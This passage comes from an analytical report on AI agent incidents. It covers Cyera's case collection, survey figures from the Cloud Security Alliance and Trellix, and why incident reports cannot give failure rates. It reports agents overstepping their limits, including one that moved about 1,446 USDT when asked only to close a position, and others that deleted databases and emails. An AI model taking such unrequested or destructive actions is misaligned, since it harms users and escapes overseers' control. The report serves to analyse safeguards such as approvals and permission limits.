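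Cyera's cases are more useful as leads to the original reports. One entry cites a GitHub issue in which a user asked Claude Code to close a single position on a cryptocurrency exchange. The agent reportedly wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, between the user's own accounts. If the report is right, a key that allowed trading but not transfers would have prevented this, provided the exchange offers one. The user could also have kept the key in a service that can only close a named position. But the issue is one user's report, and Halamish and Tokarev mention no confirmation from Anthropic or the exchange.

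A revised version of the study, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, recommends five controls: approval for irreversible actions, permissions no wider than the user's, checks at the moment of action, limits on cost and call rate, and a log of every action. These are sensible, but the claim that they would have prevented most of the 344 cases is an untested judgement made in hindsight. It also assumes that people refuse the right requests, and participants in Yan's experiment often didn't. Cyera also has a product to sell, Agent Guardian, and *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) was part of its launch.

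### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

Incident collections can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they include only some of the failures and don't record how many times something could have failed. Sixty-five deletions would be alarming among 1,000 agents with access to production data but much less so among 10 million, and nobody has counted those agents.

The count of failures is also skewed. The deletion of a database in nine seconds makes the news, while a record altered by an agent may go unnoticed for years. Cyera acknowledges this bias. Companies can also choose not to disclose a leaked password. Other failures can be overcounted because one event can produce many reports. The accounts of Yue's inbox all come from her own posts, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated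 summary, adds another record but no new first-hand account.

Trends in incident reports have the same weakness. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents. Their explanation is plausible, but journalists and users were probably also paying more attention by then.

These sources almost never record successful checks. If Railway's API had refused the PocketOS call, there would have been no incident to report. The reports therefore can't be used to compare guarded agents with unguarded ones, or to estimate how often guard code makes a wrong decision.

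Surveys at least cover a known group of companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 65 per cent of organisations had had a security incident caused by AI agents in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a figure of 95 per cent, from a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because Trellix counted any insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system, however minor. Both count companies with at least one incident, so they don't show how often agents fail.

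A company can work out how often its own agent fails because its logs include the calls that went well. The shop can use the random sample that its staff review to estimate what share of its refunds are wrong.
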